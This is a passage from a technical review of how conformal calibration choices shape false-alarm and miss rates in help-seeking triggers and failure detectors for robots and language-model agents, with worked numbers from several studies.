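The calibration cases also affect how often an agent asks for help. Calibrating on cases that needed help limits only missed failures, while calibrating on cases that went well limits only false alarms. Some of the over-caution that people attribute to conformal prediction may therefore come from choosing which error to limit.

### The same score with either error limited

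A trigger can score each case, with a higher score meaning that help is more likely to be needed. To keep the miss rate at or below α, the designer collects N cases that needed help, sets the threshold at the ⌊(N+1)α⌋-th smallest of their scores (rounding down), and has the agent ask at or above it. By the usual ranking argument, a new case that needs help falls below the threshold at most α of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α instead, the designer collects N cases that went well, sets the threshold at the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of their scores (rounding up), and has the agent ask only above it.

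Calibrating each class separately matters most when one class is rare. If 5% of cases need help, a model that always predicts "fine" is right 95% of the time but misses every case that needs help.

The bell-curve model used earlier shows how much the other error suffers. Let the scores of harmless cases have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let those of cases needing help follow the same curve shifted up by d. A fifth of a normal curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, so holding misses to 20% puts the threshold at d − 0.84. The false-alarm rate is then

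1 − Φ(d − 0.84),

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal curve below z. The table also shows the reverse choice, with false alarms held to 5%.

| Separation d | AUC | False alarms when misses are 20% | Misses when false alarms are 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 63% | 87% |
| 1 | 76% | 44% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 98% | 1.5% | 9% |

The entropy baseline of Karli and colleagues, with its false-alarm rate of about 64%, behaves like a score with d ≈ 0.55. Under this model, if they had calibrated it on harmless steps with a 5% limit on false alarms, it would have caught only an estimated 14% of the steps that needed help, and would have looked reckless rather than over-cautious.

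Neither limit controls precision, the share of alarms that are right, because precision also depends on how often help is needed. If one case in twenty needs help and 20% of those cases are missed, only a quarter of the alarms are right when d = 2.

A single threshold can hold both errors to 20% only if d is at least 1.68. With a weaker score, a designer who calibrates both classes gets some prediction sets that contain both "needs help" and "fine". At d = 0.5, this happens for scores between −0.34 and 0.84, which include 43% of the cases in each class. If the agent asks for help in these cases, it raises false alarms in 63% of the fine cases and misses 20% of the cases that need help. If it carries on, it raises false alarms in 20% of the fine cases and misses 63% of the cases that need help. The prediction sets are the same either way, so the rule for acting on an uncertain set determines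 whether the agent is over-cautious.

### When uncertainty means leaving a case alone

KnowNo asks for help when the set holds several options. *Intervening With Confidence* (Shoush and Dumas, 2022), an earlier study of business processes, used the opposite rule. It used two collections of loan application records, covering about 44,000 applications in total. A bad outcome meant that the bank cancelled the application or the customer refused the offer, and the intervention was to make a second offer. Because staff can handle only so many interventions, Shoush and Dumas wanted to avoid wasting any.

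The system intervenes only if the predicted probability of a bad outcome is above 0.5, a causal model predicts that the intervention would help, and the prediction set contains only the bad outcome. If the set contains both outcomes, the system does nothing. A lower allowed error rate puts both outcomes in more of the sets, so extra conformal caution leads to fewer interventions.

Allowing a very high error level also reduces interventions, because many prediction sets are empty. For two of the three nonconformity scores that Shoush and Dumas tested, the number of sets containing only the bad outcome peaked at an error level of 40% on one collection and 20% on the other. They used those levels in their comparisons, so the coverage guarantee was weak, at 60% on the first collection.

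With limited staff, the conformal rules directed a larger share of interventions to applications that would otherwise have ended badly. They also increased the total gain on the smaller collection, but only one of the three scores clearly did so on the larger collection. With unlimited staff, rules without conformal prediction did about as well. The benefit may have little to do with conformal prediction itself, because with two possible outcomes, the simplest of the three methods amounts to raising the 0.5 threshold on the same probability, which a designer could do directly.

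### Failure detectors calibrated on successful runs

Researchers who build failure detectors for learned robot policies often calibrate them on successful runs, partly because failures are hard to collect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) notes that provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a robot can fail in too many ways for a labelled dataset to cover.

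Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which needs no failed runs at all. It trains a score on successful demonstrations, and a high value means that the robot's situation or planned action looks unfamiliar. The threshold changes over the course of a run:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h × s(t).

Xu and colleagues split the successful calibration runs into two groups. They use the first group to compute the average score μ(t) at each time and, in most of their tests, a spread s(t) that ignores the most extreme runs. For each run in the second group, they find the largest rise above the average, measured in units of s(t). They choose h so that 95% of these largest rises fall below it. Suppose h is 2. If the average score is 1.0 with a spread of 0.2 early in the task, and 2.0 with a spread of 0.5 later, the thresholds are 1.4 and 3.0.

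Each run contributes one number, as in KnowNo's multi-step calibration. The 5% limit therefore applies to false alarms over a whole run, however many steps it has.

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs left alone. With the best-performing score in each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. If the false alarm rate were exactly at the 5% limit, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the detector flagged 57% of failed runs. A designer who had to pick one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

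They also tested the time-varying threshold on STAC, an older detector that measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree and normally uses a constant threshold. The table gives average times, in time steps, for four simulated tasks under normal conditions.

| Task | Successful run ends | Alarm, constant threshold | Alarm, time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a square nut on a rod | 151 | 352 | 119 |
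| Moving a can | 116 | 384 | 306 |
| Assembling a tool frame | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 469 | 655 | 313 |

With the constant threshold, the average alarm came long after a successful robot would have finished, too late for help to be much use. The time-varying threshold made alarms earlier in all four tasks, though they still came late in the can task. Accuracy improved in five of eight settings and fell in the other three, counting versions of the tasks in which the camera was bumped partway through.

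Calibrating on successes does not prevent over-caution when conditions change. In one test, a robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. When Xu and colleagues calibrated only on ordinary runs, most of the detectors they tried did worse in changed conditions like these, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. They call this "over-conservative" and suggest it happened because the robot's successes in unfamiliar conditions were slower and jerkier than usual. Separate thresholds for the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting successful runs in each new setting. The calibration sets were also small, with as few as 12 runs to determine h, while the usual formula requires at least 19 for a 5% limit.

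*SAFE* also calibrates on successful runs, and it tests its detector on tasks not used in training or calibration. False alarms stayed close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. On a real robot arm, the better version of the detector had an AUC of 87% on familiar tasks and 64% on new ones. In the bell-curve model, an AUC of 64% corresponds to a separation of about 0.5, so the detector would miss 87% of failures if it held false alarms to 5%.

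The paper argues that in dangerous settings a missed failure can be far more catastrophic than a false alarm. If so, its guarantee limits the less serious error, false alarms. A designer who wanted to limit missed failures could instead calibrate on the failed runs, which the detector already needs for training.

*SAFE* also compares the timing of the alarms with when a person watching recordings of failed runs would have stepped in. With π0-FAST on the LIBERO simulations and a false-alarm limit of 15%, the detector predicted 40% of failures after only the first time step. Such an early alarm probably means that the detector recognizes situations in which the policy tends to fail, since the policy has hardly had time to make a mistake. A person who responded to it would have to do nearly the whole task.

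Römer and colleagues try to reduce false alarms with FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only when the robot's recent observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are also uncertain. Either sign alone can be misleading, because a policy can often cope with something new, and its actions can be briefly uncertain in a run that succeeds. FIPER adds up a score for each sign over a short window and checks whether the total exceeds that sign's own time-varying threshold, calibrated on successful runs.

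Requiring both signs can't produce more false alarms than either sign alone, so a 5% limit on each still holds for the pair. If the two kinds of false alarm were independent, the combined rate would be at most 0.25%. But requiring both also misses more failures. If each sign appears in 80% of failures, both might appear together in as few as 60%. Even so, Römer and colleagues report that FIPER was more accurate than existing detectors and raised alarms earlier across five simulated and real environments. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends the SAFE detector to changed conditions and also calibrates on successful runs.

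### Adding up evidence over a run

A sequential test can combine weak signs of trouble from many steps and still limit false alarms over the whole run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply this idea to language-model agents. After each action, a separate model called a verifier scores the run so far. The test starts from the assumption that the run will succeed and tracks the ratio

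M(t) = (probability of the scores so far in a failing run) / (probability of the same scores in a successful run).

Suppose the verifier gives a poor score at 60% of steps in failing runs and 30% in successful ones, independently at each step. A poor score then doubles M, and a good one multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If M starts at 1, five poor scores in a row raise it to 32.

In a successful run, M behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. At each step, it has a 30% chance of doubling and a 70% chance of shrinking to 0.57 of its value, so it stays the same on average. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So if the agent stops when M reaches 20, it stops at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last.

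In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step to predict success from the scores so far, and convert its prediction into an estimate of M. Because the estimate may be wrong, they replace the threshold of 20 with one based on calibration data. They find the highest value of M in each successful calibration run and set the threshold so that, with high probability, the false-alarm rate stays within the limit.

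Calibrating the test to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the test never stops a run, whereas KnowNo with too little data asks for help every time. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. The test would then classify a run as failing until the evidence shows otherwise, so with too little data it would classify every run as a failure.

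Across six datasets and three agents, their test controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than thresholds set directly on the verifier's scores. On one dataset, stopping runs early used 80% of the tokens but kept at most 90% of the agent's original accuracy.

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose warning signs to suit the sequential test. Their monitor is a short list of readable rules about events such as repeated actions and tool errors, and it fires at a step if any rule applies. Each firing increases the evidence that the run needs intervention, and each quiet step reduces it. The researchers therefore search for rules that fire persistently in failing runs and less often in successful ones.

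Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, as the agent. The monitor learned seven rules from 180 runs and was tested on the other 120. It can stop a run between steps 50 and 500, once the evidence, which starts at 1, reaches 100. With their chosen values, each firing multiplies the evidence by about 1.066 and each quiet step multiplies it by about 0.77. Stopping a run therefore takes at least 73 firings, and one quiet step cancels about four of them.

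| | Failing runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 29 | 3 |
| Allowed to finish | 69 | 19 |
| Share stopped | 29.6% | 13.6% |

The monitor saved 34.5% of the tokens but missed about 70% of the failures, partly because the search for rules was allowed to disregard up to 60% of the failing training runs. It raised false alarms on three of only 22 successful runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

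About 91% of the stopped runs were failures, but 82% of all test runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been right almost as often. The success rate rose from 18.3% across all test runs to 21.6% among those the monitor let finish, while the number of solved problems fell from 22 to 19. Chen and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error under certain stability assumptions. Requiring more evidence lowers the limit on false alarms but eventually makes the guarantee of detecting failures meaningless.

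In the bell-curve model, these results correspond to a separation of about 0.56, almost the same as for Karli and colleagues' entropy baseline. Yet the baseline raised many false alarms and missed few failures, while Chen and colleagues' monitor did the reverse. The comparison is rough because one study counts steps of a robot arm and the other counts whole runs of a coding agent. But it suggests that scores of similar quality can produce an over-cautious trigger or a very permissive one, depending on which error the designer limits.
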